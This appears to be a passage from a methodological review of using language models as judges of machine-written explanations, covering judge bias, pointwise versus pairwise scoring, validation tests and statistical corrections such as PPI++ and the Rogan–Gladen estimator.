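The study measures the importance of each factor with omega-squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for. For a factor with k options and N explanations, it is

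ω² = (k − 1)(F − 1) / ((k − 1)(F − 1) + N)

where F is the variation between the options' averages relative to the variation within each option. For the three writers and the expert criterion, F is 332.15, so ω² is 662.3 / 1,322.3, or 0.50. Which model wrote the explanation therefore accounts for half of the variation in expert relevance.

| Factor | Highest and lowest average score | ω² across the four criteria |
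|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the explanation | 4.66 and 3.90 | 0.20–0.50 |
| Kind of prompt | 4.44 and 4.01 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Forecasting method (three machine-learning methods) | 4.38 and 4.19 | 0.00–0.12 |
| Attributions from SHAP or LIME, or none | 4.28 and 4.24 | 0.00–0.02 |

The last row is the most worrying if the scores should reward substance. Attributions were the best information the writers had about the reasons for a forecast, but including them hardly changed the scores. Relevance to lay readers averaged 4.32 with SHAP, 4.31 with LIME and 4.31 without either. Only relevance to experts clearly improved, by less than 0.2 points.

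Writers without attributions still had the previous weeks' consumption, the time of year and the method's past errors, and a language model can easily produce plausible reasons from these. A judge that scores for a lay reader apparently rates those reasons about as highly as reasons based on attributions. The accuracy criterion couldn't reveal the difference because its instructions were not to penalise a writer for leaving out information it never had.

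The writer's large effect could come from substance, style or both. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored almost the same on accuracy (4.71 and 4.73), but DeepSeek-R1 scored about half a point higher on each of the other three criteria. For helpfulness, the difference between the averages was 1.55 times the typical spread of scores within each group (Cohen's d). DeepSeek-R1 may well have explained the same facts more usefully, but its writing may also just have appealed to the judges, since the study had no human ratings to compare with theirs.

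The choice of prompt mattered less, and it seems doubtful that asking a model to think step by step makes its explanations worse, as Lukassen and colleagues conclude. Their conclusion rests on average scores of 4.17 with that prompt and 4.35 with a plain instruction. But DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring writer, was never given the step-by-step prompt because it already reasons by default. The other two writers averaged about 4.1 over all prompts, so 4.17 is slightly better than usual for them. In a separate ranking of all eight prompts, which can't have included DeepSeek-R1, the step-by-step prompt came third, just ahead of the plain instruction.

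### Do judges prefer their own family's writing?

DeepSeek-R1 was also a judge, so self-preference could account for some of its high scores, but the paper gives only scores averaged over both judges. DeepSeek-R1 led GPT-4o by 0.50 in helpfulness. If GPT-4 scored both models' explanations equally, DeepSeek-R1 must have scored its own one point higher than GPT-4o's. That would be a very large preference when nearly all the averages are around 4 or 5, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the whole lead. GPT-4 may also have favoured GPT-4o, which would have reduced the lead.

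Separate scores from each judge would make it possible to measure the preference. One would subtract GPT-4o's average from DeepSeek-R1's, once with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and once with GPT-4, and compare the two differences:

preference = (difference with DeepSeek-R1 as judge) − (difference with GPT-4 as judge)

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 gave its own explanations 4.9 and GPT-4o's 4.2, while GPT-4 gave the same two sets 4.6 and 4.3. The differences would be 0.7 and 0.3, and subtracting the second from the first would give a preference of 0.4. A real difference in quality would affect both judges' scores and cancel out, as would one judge being more generous overall. The 0.4 would therefore reflect the two judges' combined favouritism, although a tendency among models from the same family to score the same kinds of explanation highly would look the same.

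Other evidence suggests that judges don't always strongly favour their own explanations when they score explanations one at a time. In the L-Defense evaluation, ChatGPT gave LLaMA2's explanations higher informativeness scores than its own on both datasets. In Arunkumar V's study of rule systems, leaving out the judges' ratings of their own explanations hardly changed the results. Neither result rules out a general preference for machine-written text, which would favour all the writers in the forecasting study alike.

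### Are the criteria separate?

Four scores are more useful than one only if they measure different things. Raters often let a good overall impression raise all their ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. If a judge does this, a fluent explanation could get a high informativeness score without containing much information.

The table shows Pearson correlations between criteria, calculated from the systems' published average scores. It leaves out CofCED, which did badly on every criterion and would raise all three of the judge's correlations on the 30 claims to about 0.99. The first two columns cover five systems, and the last two add G-Defense, whose scores Wang and colleagues published later.

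| Criteria | Volunteers, 30 claims | Judge, 30 claims | Judge, all of RAWFC | Judge, all of LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness and soundness | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Informativeness and readability | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Soundness and readability | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The judge's informativeness and soundness scores are so closely related that the soundness score adds little to a comparison of systems. Readability scores are more distinct on RAWFC, but not on LIAR-RAW.

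A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because a good system may really be better at everything. Cases where one quality should change and another should not are more revealing. For example, readability shouldn't depend on whether an explanation supports the right verdict, at least when language models write all the explanations. But the volunteers' scores for misleadingness and readability have a correlation of −0.97 across the five systems, compared with only −0.23 for the judge's scores. The volunteers seem to have been more prone to the halo effect than the judge, although five systems are very few.

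The judge also distinguished informativeness from soundness in L-Defense's competing explanations. For half-true claims, explanations for "true" scored 0.30 points higher than explanations for "false" on informativeness, but only 0.01 points higher on soundness. If the judge had given each text an overall grade, the two gaps should have been similar.

ChatGPT-full may be an example of the opposite. Its readability score fell from 4.69 on RAWFC to 3.99 on LIAR-RAW, and its informativeness and soundness scores also fell. ChatGPT-claim, which uses the same model, scored 4.50 for readability on LIAR-RAW. The judge may have marked ChatGPT-full's explanations down for readability because they contained little information, or the reports in the prompt may have made the writing worse. The averages are consistent with either possibility.

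More detailed instructions might help the scorer judge each criterion separately. In the forecasting study, each criterion had its own description of all five scores and its own evaluation steps. Across the eight kinds of prompt, average accuracy and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.25 (calculated from the published averages). Explanations from prompts with examples had the highest average helpfulness, at 4.53, but one of the lower averages for accuracy, at 4.33. The results may also differ from L-Defense's because accuracy and helpfulness have less in common than informativeness and soundness.

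### Can a reader work out the verdict?

An alternative to rating an explanation is to test whether a reader can infer a verdict from it, as Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) did in *Generating Unsupervised Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*. Their system uses replies to classify social media rumours as true, false or unverified. It estimates how much each post contributed to its verdict, and a language model summarises the most important posts as an explanation.

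The researchers gave ChatGPT the claim and the explanation, but not the system's verdict. ChatGPT had to decide whether the explanation was irrelevant or confirmed that the claim was true, false or unverified. The prompt defined each answer and included ten worked examples. If ChatGPT chose a verdict, the researchers compared it with the system's.

They tested four types of explanation on 1,233 conversations, namely summaries of three sets of posts and the single most important post. The table gives the results for the better of two methods of identifying important posts.

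| ChatGPT's answer | Single most important post | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict follows | 67% | 22–25% |
| A different verdict from the system's | 21% | 46–49% |
| The same verdict as the system's | 11% | 27–30% |

The summaries were clearly more informative than single posts. In a conversation about the shooting of a soldier in Ottawa, for example, the most important post was an insult directed at Muslims, which doesn't help readers decide whether the report was true. A separate classifier labelled 64% of the uninformative posts as not addressing the truth of the rumour.

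But the summaries were poor at conveying the system's own verdict. When they suggested a verdict, it matched the system's only 35–40% of the time (calculated from the table's unrounded figures), compared with 35% for single posts. If the three verdicts were equally common, random matches would give 33%. Most of the improvement therefore came from suggesting any verdict more often, rather than from matching the system's verdict more reliably.

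The number of posts summarised could also change the verdict a summary suggested. In the Ottawa example, the system had predicted "unverified". The summary of a small set of posts suggested "false" because most users thought the media were wrong, while the summary of a larger set suggested "unverified" because users were sceptical. Both summaries describe what users believed, and the judge was instructed to count users' belief or denial as confirmation.

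Bilal and colleagues report that language models can match the level of agreement among humans when evaluating these summaries, and conclude that automatic evaluation is good enough to use at scale. This task is easier to define than rating informativeness from 1 to 5, because the judge chooses a verdict without having to decide how much background is enough.

### When a wrong explanation passes

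An explanation can pass this test while defending a wrong verdict, and the more convincing it is, the more likely it is to pass. If L-Defense had given the verdict "true" in the Supreme Court example, a judge that accepted its explanation would also have answered "true", and the explanation would have counted as a success.

Comparing the judge's answer with the gold label would solve this problem but not two others. The judge might have picked up the correct verdict in training and give it even when the explanation is useless. An explanation can also pass just by stating a verdict. L-Defense's explanation for "false" in this example ends with the statement that "the claim is deemed false", so the judge could ignore everything before that. Removing such sentences before the test would make the result depend more on the reasons.

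People's verdicts are better evidence of whether explanations help, and Wang and colleagues collected some for both of their systems. Ten annotators judged 30 RAWFC claims, both from the claim alone and with L-Defense's explanations. Wang and colleagues present the answers as confusion matrices, tables that count how often people chose each label for claims with each gold label, with the counts averaged over the annotators and rounded. They report that the explanations considerably reduced the number of errors.

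To evaluate G-Defense, Wang and colleagues had five annotators judge 30 claims in three conditions: without an explanation, with L-Defense's explanation and with G-Defense's. The annotators again made far fewer errors with explanations, and G-Defense did slightly better than L-Defense.

These results are encouraging, but annotators could have improved just by adopting the system's verdicts, without following its reasoning. L-Defense gets about 61% of RAWFC verdicts right and G-Defense about 65%, so someone who always adopted the system's verdict would be right about 18 or 19 times out of 30, compared with 10 for someone guessing among three labels. That alone could produce a large drop in errors and a small advantage for G-Defense.

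A condition in which people see only the system's verdict would show whether the explanation adds anything. Counting errors separately for claims the system gets right and claims it gets wrong would also help. A useful explanation should help people judge the first group without making them much worse at judging the second, whereas a merely persuasive one would push them towards the system's verdict on both. With 30 claims, only about 11 or 12 would be in the second group, so the experiment would need a considerably larger sample.

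## Is it more reliable to score explanations one at a time or to compare them?

Which method is more reliable depends on the purpose. A judge that compares two explanations can detect differences that a five-point scale misses, but irrelevant features such as a confident tone also sway it more. Scoring takes less compute, and a comparison can't show whether either explanation is good enough to publish.

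### What does comparing cost?

A pointwise judge needs one call per explanation, so n systems take n calls per claim for each criterion. A pairwise judge needs a call for every pair of systems, which makes

n(n − 1) / 2

calls per claim. The number doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For six systems and the 200 claims in the RAWFC test set, the totals are:

| Method | Calls per claim | Calls for 200 claims | Extra calls for a seventh system |
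|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 6 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Comparing, one order | 15 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Comparing, both orders | 30 | 6,000 | 2,400 |

Scoring the four criteria separately multiplies all of these by four. Each comparison also uses more tokens than a single score because the prompt contains two explanations.

Judging each pair in only one order saves money but is risky. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six fairly small models compare school texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. When the two texts swapped places, GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 20% of the pairs of school texts and 27% of the pairs of essays. In almost all of these cases, it had favoured whichever school text came first or whichever essay came second. A fixed correction for position would therefore have made one of the two results worse.

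Scores also let a later paper add a system and reuse the old numbers, but only if the judge, the prompt and the scale stay the same. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four open models rate the same answers for factual quality from 1 to 5, and the models agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.235), so a 4 from one judge doesn't mean the same as a 4 from another. Wang and colleagues therefore had a good reason to keep GPT-3.5 as the judge for G-Defense, since with a newer judge they would have had to score all the older systems again.

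### Does a confident tone win comparisons?

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily tone sways each method. Four open judges evaluated pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, but was told not to change any factual claims, even false ones. A judge's preference had flipped if it now favoured the rewritten answer.

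Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in 9% when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7. The three tones had nearly the same effect. Larger judges weren't clearly more resistant. With comparisons, the flip rate was 38% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and 33% for the 3-billion one, but the larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one.

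Some of the flips may have been justified, because a rewrite can make a clumsy answer clearer without adding facts. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many. Justified flips wouldn't explain the gap between the methods, since both judged the same rewrites. However, the scores may have been more stable because of frequent ties rather than better judgment, since a method that usually returns a tie will rarely flip. In another test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions in a prompt, such as to write exactly three paragraphs, and differed only in tone, so a tie was correct. Their scores tied in 85–93% of cases, whereas judges that compared the answers called a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed it.

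A third test helps to rule out that scoring is just insensitive to differences between answers. One answer followed all the instructions, and the other broke one, two or three of them but had an assertive tone. The tone made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions. Scoring remained about as accurate as before, so it still responded to whether an answer followed the instructions.

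Formatting rules are much easier to check than an argument, so individual scores may be more easily swayed by tone when the criterion is soundness. But comparisons clearly risk rewarding a confident tone too. Suppose one explanation of the Supreme Court claim is that the available reports mention no such ruling, and another makes the same point but adds that this proves beyond doubt that the claim is false. The second might well win, even though the evidence is equally thin in both and the first describes it more accurately.

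Developers could exploit this. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, the chatbots climbed considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

### How can there be a winner when the scores are equal?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge two answers to each of 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. The judges still picked winners when comparing the answers directly, but on average 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The verdict hardly ever changed for about half of the tasks, while for 28% of tasks more than one in five comparisons went against the most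 common verdict.

Comparing two explanations can produce a winner even when the difference between them is too small to affect their scores. Suppose a judge's probabilities imply average soundness scores of 3.9 and 4.1. Both round to 4, but in a comparison the difference of 0.2 is enough to decide the winner. So is a difference in tone or position if the explanations are otherwise equal. Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem, since Yagubyan's judges could also answer "tie".

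The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, describes this mathematically. Each text has a strength, and the probability that text A beats text B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two strengths. If they differ by 3, the stronger text wins 95% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, it wins only 55% of the time, so a single comparison says almost nothing about which text is better, even though it names a winner.

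The small gaps between average scores don't prove that the answers were equal, so they don't establish Yagubyan's conclusion that comparisons amplify differences that don't exist. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, but the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of only about 0.12 (calculated from the published variance). A gap of 0.36 on one task would therefore be a real difference in that judge's scores. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so a typical pair would probably give more stable results.

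Brocai and Becker argue that such instability matters less than it seems if the aim is a ranking. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when the order was swapped for 66% of the pairs of school texts closest in difficulty, but for 96% of those furthest apart. In an extreme case, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as a judge that kept its verdict for 78%. This is because verdicts on close pairs are nearly random, and random errors cancel out over many comparisons.

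The effect of tone doesn't cancel out in this way. If one fact-checking system always writes more confidently than another, it gains an advantage on every close pair, and using 200 claims would only make the false result look more certain. Repeating each comparison would make the verdicts more stable but no less biased. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to match the verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability. At that rate, comparing every pair of six systems on 200 claims would take 33,000 calls.

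### What do separate scores hide?

The strongest evidence against scoring answers one at a time comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores to see whether the judge could tell answers to the same prompt apart.

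The two figures differ because some prompts get better answers than others, whichever model writes them. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's. A small example with fact-checking shows how misleading this can be:

| Explanation | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claim, explanation A | 5 | 4 |
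| Easy claim, explanation B | 4 | 5 |
| Hard claim, explanation A | 2 | 1 |
| Hard claim, explanation B | 1 | 2 |

The overall correlation is 0.8, which most researchers would be pleased with, yet the judge prefers the worse explanation of both claims.

To measure how useful the scores are for choosing an answer, Landesberg calculates how much of the possible improvement over a random choice they achieve:

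recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

GPT-5 achieved 21% of the possible improvement in the average reference score of the chosen answers. It picked the best of four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, partly because many scores were tied. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of cases. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, as G-Eval does, would break many of these ties.

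Comparing the answers directly helped a lot when there were only two. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The pairs include 500 with one deliberately bad answer, which inflates recovery somewhat. Stronger evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs that the judge had scored equally but whose reference scores differed, where direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. So when scores are equal, the winner of a direct comparison often reflects more than noise or style, contrary to what Yagubyan's results might suggest.

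The results conflict when there are four answers. In a large but incomplete set of comparisons, recovery was 51%, against 21% for scores. In a smaller test that covered every possible pair, comparing did worse than scoring and used more than twice as many tokens. Recovery was 12% for comparisons and 26% for scores with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and 69% and 80% with GPT-5. The small test may well be unrepresentative, because it used only 100 and 40 prompts respectively, and GPT-5's scores recovered 80% in it but 21% in the main experiment. Landesberg also used the reference scores that came with the data and did not rebuild them from people's votes.

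A related problem is that scores can bunch together. In *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes market research reports, a model scored 20 reports separately and gave all of them between 6.5 and 8.25. Its scores from pairwise comparisons correlated well with the ratings of two human reviewers. The judge in the L-Defense evaluation also bunched its scores.

Still, separate scores can rank texts well. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, a model's separate scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with a scale built from human comparisons, versus 0.85 for experts who scored the same texts directly. The bunching of scores in *MaRGen* may therefore be due more to that judge, its prompt or the similarity of the reports than to separate scoring.

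### How do other answers in view change a score?

A score could also change because the judge sees other texts next to the one it is rating. Guerra and colleagues tested this with questions that have known answers, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Six judges rated the same answer for factual quality twice, once by itself and once with statements from six named people about the same question. Depending on the case, all six people were right, all six were wrong, or three were right and three wrong.

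On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher if the six people were right and lower if they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two other judges tended to do the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted. Perhaps some judges rate an answer higher when it appears alongside good answers, while others measure it against them, but the study doesn't test either explanation. The published effects are parameters of a statistical model, so they don't translate directly into points on the rating scale.

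The six statements were background, not competing answers for the judge to grade, so this setup differs somewhat from pairwise judging. An additional test by Tripathi and colleagues comes closer. Two Llama models ranked three answers, then ranked them again after the researchers replaced the third. The order of the other two reversed in 7–17% of cases, though ordinary instability may account for part of that.

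Researchers who put several fact-checking explanations in one prompt to save calls could therefore change the scores. This also affects comparisons between L-Defense's two explanations of a claim. In the Supreme Court example, the explanation for "false" might look careful next to the one about Amy Coney Barrett, but evasive next to one that traces the story to the blog post.

### Do these results apply to explanations?

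Most of this evidence comes from chatbot answers, exam-style questions and essays. The cost calculation applies unchanged to explanations, and so does the problem of ties, which should be worse on a scale with only five scores. The other effects could be quite different in size. Two explanations of the same claim may argue for opposite verdicts, and a judge without evidence then has to fact-check the claim to tell which is better. Having both sides did little to help ChatGPT choose a verdict from L-Defense's competing explanations.

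The closest test is on counterspeech, meaning replies that argue against hateful posts. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, used 1,400 replies that experts had scored on four criteria. One criterion, coherence, resembles soundness. It measures whether a reply gives specific and coherent arguments against the post. Twelve open models scored each reply separately and also compared different replies to the same post with each other.

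The judge that agreed best with the experts, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 on coherence when it compared replies directly. When Alali and colleagues derived the winner from the scores it gave each reply separately, kappa rose to 0.35. With another judge, Mixtral 8×7B, it rose from 0.07 to 0.34. These are selected results, so they don't show that scoring is always better. The test also favours scoring, because the researchers derived the correct answers from the experts' separate scores. In half of the coherence pairs, the experts had given both replies the same score, so a method that often produces ties has an advantage.

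Agreement with the experts was low with both methods, at least for these models, which were all available by early 2025. The judges agreed far more with one another. When comparing replies on coherence, two judges reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. If several judges prefer the same explanation, it may be only because they favor the same kind of writing.

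### Which method suits which purpose?

For ranking systems, it makes sense to start with separate scores. They take fewer calls, and their averages ranked systems very well in Arunkumar V's study. If two systems score similarly, as the two versions of L-Defense did, one can then compare just those two. Comparing them in both orders on 200 claims would take 400 calls, for a total of 1,600 with the original scores. The better system would have to win on about 57% of the claims to rule out chance. Even then, tone could decide the result, because the two versions use different models to write their explanations.

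To choose which explanation to show, a judge must be able to tell apart explanations of the same claim, and a correlation across all claims is poor evidence that it can. Direct comparison is worth trying if there are two candidates, especially if their scores tie. If swapping their order changes the winner, it's safer to call it a tie. With more candidates, scoring them all once and then rescoring the top two if they are close saves calls. In a simulation by Landesberg, this picked the best of four answers 51.0% of the time with 7.7 calls per prompt, compared with 51.4% for scoring every answer five times, which took 20 calls, and 48.4% for scoring each answer once.

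Checking whether an explanation meets a minimum standard requires scoring it on its own, because one of two bad explanations will still win a comparison. Mao and colleagues make the same point about marking students' work, where each answer needs its own mark. Zangooei and colleagues describe judges that check each step an AI agent takes before it continues, when there may be no alternative to compare it with.

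But a minimum standard also depends on what each score means, which matters much less for a ranking. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate answers that were known to be correct. The judges gave a 4 or 5 to 97.5% of them when the prompt included the correct answer, but to only 73% when it didn't. Without it, a website that published only texts scoring at least 4 would have rejected about a quarter of the correct answers.

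## How can a judge be tested and its scores corrected?

A team can test a judge by altering explanations in known ways and checking whether the score that should change does. It can also compare the judge's scores with human ratings on a random sample of explanations, and use that sample to correct the judge's averages. About 50 human-rated explanations per system are enough to remove most of a one-point bias, but far too few to distinguish two systems that differ by a tenth of a point. The correction becomes unreliable once developers train a system on the judge's scores.

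### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the team fixes the quality of the explanations in advance. It starts with explanations that a person has checked and found good on all four criteria. This one for the Supreme Court claim relies on what Snopes found:

> The claim goes back to a December 2019 blog post whose headline announced a landmark Supreme Court decision. The post does not support that headline, so the claim is false.

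The team then makes several copies, changes one thing in each, and writes down beforehand how the scores should react.

| Change | Expected reaction | Scores that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with an equally long and fluent argument for "true" | Misleadingness rises, ideally from 1 to 5 | Informativeness, readability |
| Remove the third sentence, or reverse it to "The post itself supports that headline" | Soundness falls | Misleadingness, readability |
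| Add padding, such as "It is important to consider all the available information" | Informativeness does not rise | Misleadingness, soundness |
| Shuffle the sentences | Readability falls | Misleadingness, informativeness |

The first and last rows omit soundness because a judge could reasonably lower that score in both. An argument for a false conclusion usually contains a gap or a false premise, and shuffled steps are harder to follow as an argument. The reversed sentence shouldn't affect misleadingness, since the text still supports the label "false".

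A judge that gives every text a 4 would pass the padding test, so the team also needs a test that adds a true and relevant fact, which should raise the informativeness score. Each set also needs a control copy that differs from the original only in wording. The control's scores will probably still differ slightly from the original's, and the size of that difference shows how much change to ignore in the other tests.

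Suppose that shuffling lowers readability by 1.5 points and raises misleadingness by 0.8, while rewording changes neither by more than 0.1. The judge would then be scoring explanations as misleading because they are incoherent, which is one suspected reason for CofCED's poor misleadingness scores. The team could rewrite the prompt and repeat the test on new explanations, since the new prompt might work only on the old ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building judges rarely keep the examples used to adjust a judge separate from those used to validate it.

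The misleadingness test is worth running both with and without the gold label in the prompt, to see how much the score depends on the judge's own fact-checking.

L-Defense and G-Defense already produce wrong-label explanations, but someone has to read them before they go into a test. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the claim is that a new amphibian species was named *Dermophis donaldtrumpi* as an unflattering reference to the president. G-Defense prompted its language model to argue that the name was not such a reference. The model wrote that the name referred to his climate change policy, which supports the claim if anything. A judge would be right to score this text as not misleading, but the test would count that correct score as an error.

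Fifty explanations per test give a rough result. If the target score moves in the right direction for 45 of them, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%. Inserted errors are also likely to be more obvious than those that systems make on their own, so passing such a test is only a minimum requirement for a judge, though failing it is strong evidence against one.

### Agreement on a human-rated sample

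For the comparison with people, the team should pick claims at random from the test set and have several people rate every system's explanation of each. It can then calculate four things for each criterion:

| Calculation | Use |
|---|---|
| Average of the judge's score minus the human score | Shows whether the judge is too generous or too strict |
| Average size of that difference, ignoring the sign | Shows how far off a single score typically is |
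| Correlation after subtracting each claim's average from both sets of scores | Shows whether the judge can choose between explanations of the same claim |
| Rank correlation between the systems' average scores | Shows whether the judge can rank systems |

Testing a judge requires a human benchmark, because annotators often agree poorly on these criteria. One option is to leave out each annotator in turn and compare that annotator's scores with the average of the others. If the judge's scores are as close to that average as the omitted annotator's, the sample gives no reason to prefer another annotator over the judge.

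A high correlation with human scores isn't enough to validate a judge, because a constant offset doesn't affect it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.45.

They then tested 54 real models on 1,994 answers to questions. Three experts had compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. These models also had to pass a test of actual agreement, which uses

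z = (model's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the experts' kappas

Nine of the 36 models failed because their z was below −1. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.818, which Han and colleagues class as "very strong". But its average kappa with the experts was 0.728, compared with 0.801 between the experts, and its z was −1.55.

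The argument about offsets is correct, but these results support it less than they seem to. The 27 models that passed both tests are the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the first threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same models without any measure of agreement. The standard deviation in the formula also comes from only three pairs of experts. Models with high correlation probably also had high agreement here because a reference answer and only three possible scores make a large offset unlikely. An offset is much more likely when a judge rates soundness from 1 to 5 without a reference, and the L-Defense judge was about a point more generous than the volunteers.

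### How many claims does a comparison need?

Even a perfect judge would give slightly different averages for a different sample of claims. When two systems explain the same claims, one can subtract one system's score from the other's for each claim. The 95% margin of error for the average difference is then

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of claims. The papers on L-Defense and G-Defense don't include s. If it is 1 point, the margins are:

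| Claims | Margin |
|---|---|
| 30 (the human evaluations) | ±0.36 |
| 200 (RAWFC test set) | ±0.14 |
| 1,251 (LIAR-RAW test set) | ±0.06 |
| 2,400 | ±0.04 |

On RAWFC, G-Defense has an average misleadingness score of 1.87, and the ChatGPT version of L-Defense has 1.91. That lead of 0.04 is well within the margin of error for 200 claims. Shrinking the margin to 0.04 would take about 2,400 claims, and RAWFC has only 2,012, including those for training. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04 would require about 4,900. The lead on LIAR-RAW is also 0.04 and also within the margin.

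A lead of 0.04 would be significant with 200 claims only if s were below 0.29. If the judge gives whole-number scores, the two systems would then need identical scores on more than nine claims in ten, which seems unlikely for systems that write quite different explanations. The lead in informativeness on RAWFC, 4.60 to 4.17, is much more secure, although it could still reflect a bias of the judge.

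Wang and colleagues used five random seeds to test the significance of differences in verdict accuracy, and G-Defense's lead over L-Defense on RAWFC is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0003). But they published no intervals for the explanation scores. G-Defense writes its explanations at a temperature of 0.8, so a second run would produce different texts and somewhat different scores. The margins in the table don't include that variation.

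### Correcting the average

More claims reduce random error but not bias, and a generous judge will be just as generous on 2,400 claims. Statisticians have a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements, called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to judges. In its simplest form, one measures the average gap between people and the judge on a small sample and adds it to the judge's average on the remaining explanations:

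corrected average = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score)

If the judge alone scores n explanations, and people and the judge both score another m, the variance of the result is

variance = s_J² / n + s_D² / m

where s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and s_D is that of the gaps. The first term is usually small because judge scores are cheap. The second depends on how many explanations people rate and how consistent the gap is.

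Suppose a judge gives 150 explanations an average soundness score of 4.60, with a standard deviation of 0.7. People rate another 50 and score them 1.10 points lower than the judge on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.9. The corrected average is 4.60 − 1.10 = 3.50. Its variance is 0.49/150 + 0.81/50 = 0.0195, which gives a margin of ±0.27. The uncorrected average would have a margin of only ±0.11 but would be more than a point too high.

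One could also ignore the judge and use only the 50 human scores. If these have a standard deviation of 1.1, the margin is ±0.30, hardly worse than with the judge. A refined version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, w:

corrected average = human average + w × (judge's average on the 150 − judge's average on the 50)

Setting w = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.68, which reduces the margin to ±0.26. People would have to rate about 67 explanations to get the same precision without the judge.

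The benefit depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and the human scores. Even with unlimited judge scores, m human ratings can't be worth more than

m / (1 − r²)

ratings without a judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that r² should be at least 0.4 for a judge to be worthwhile, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. At 0.4, 50 ratings are worth at most 83, and at 0.2 at most 63. In the example, r² is 0.33. The saving is therefore modest, and on criteria where people barely agree with one another it could be close to zero.

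The quality of the human ratings also limits the accuracy of the corrected score. If five strict people rate the sample, the corrected score will be strict too, and adding more claims won't average that out.

### Pass-or-fail scores and another correction

If the judge only decides whether an explanation passes, one can instead correct for its two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of good explanations that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

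corrected share = (share that passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In one of their examples, a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of the explanations are sound, this judge passes 60% overall, and the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5, the correct share.

But the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. The table gives the margins for 200 human labels and unlimited judge scores, calculated from the published variance formulas.

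| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.9 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 |
| Simple correction by the average gap | ±6.0 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 |

With this judge, using the Rogan–Gladen formula is worse than not using the judge at all. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. None of the seven they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

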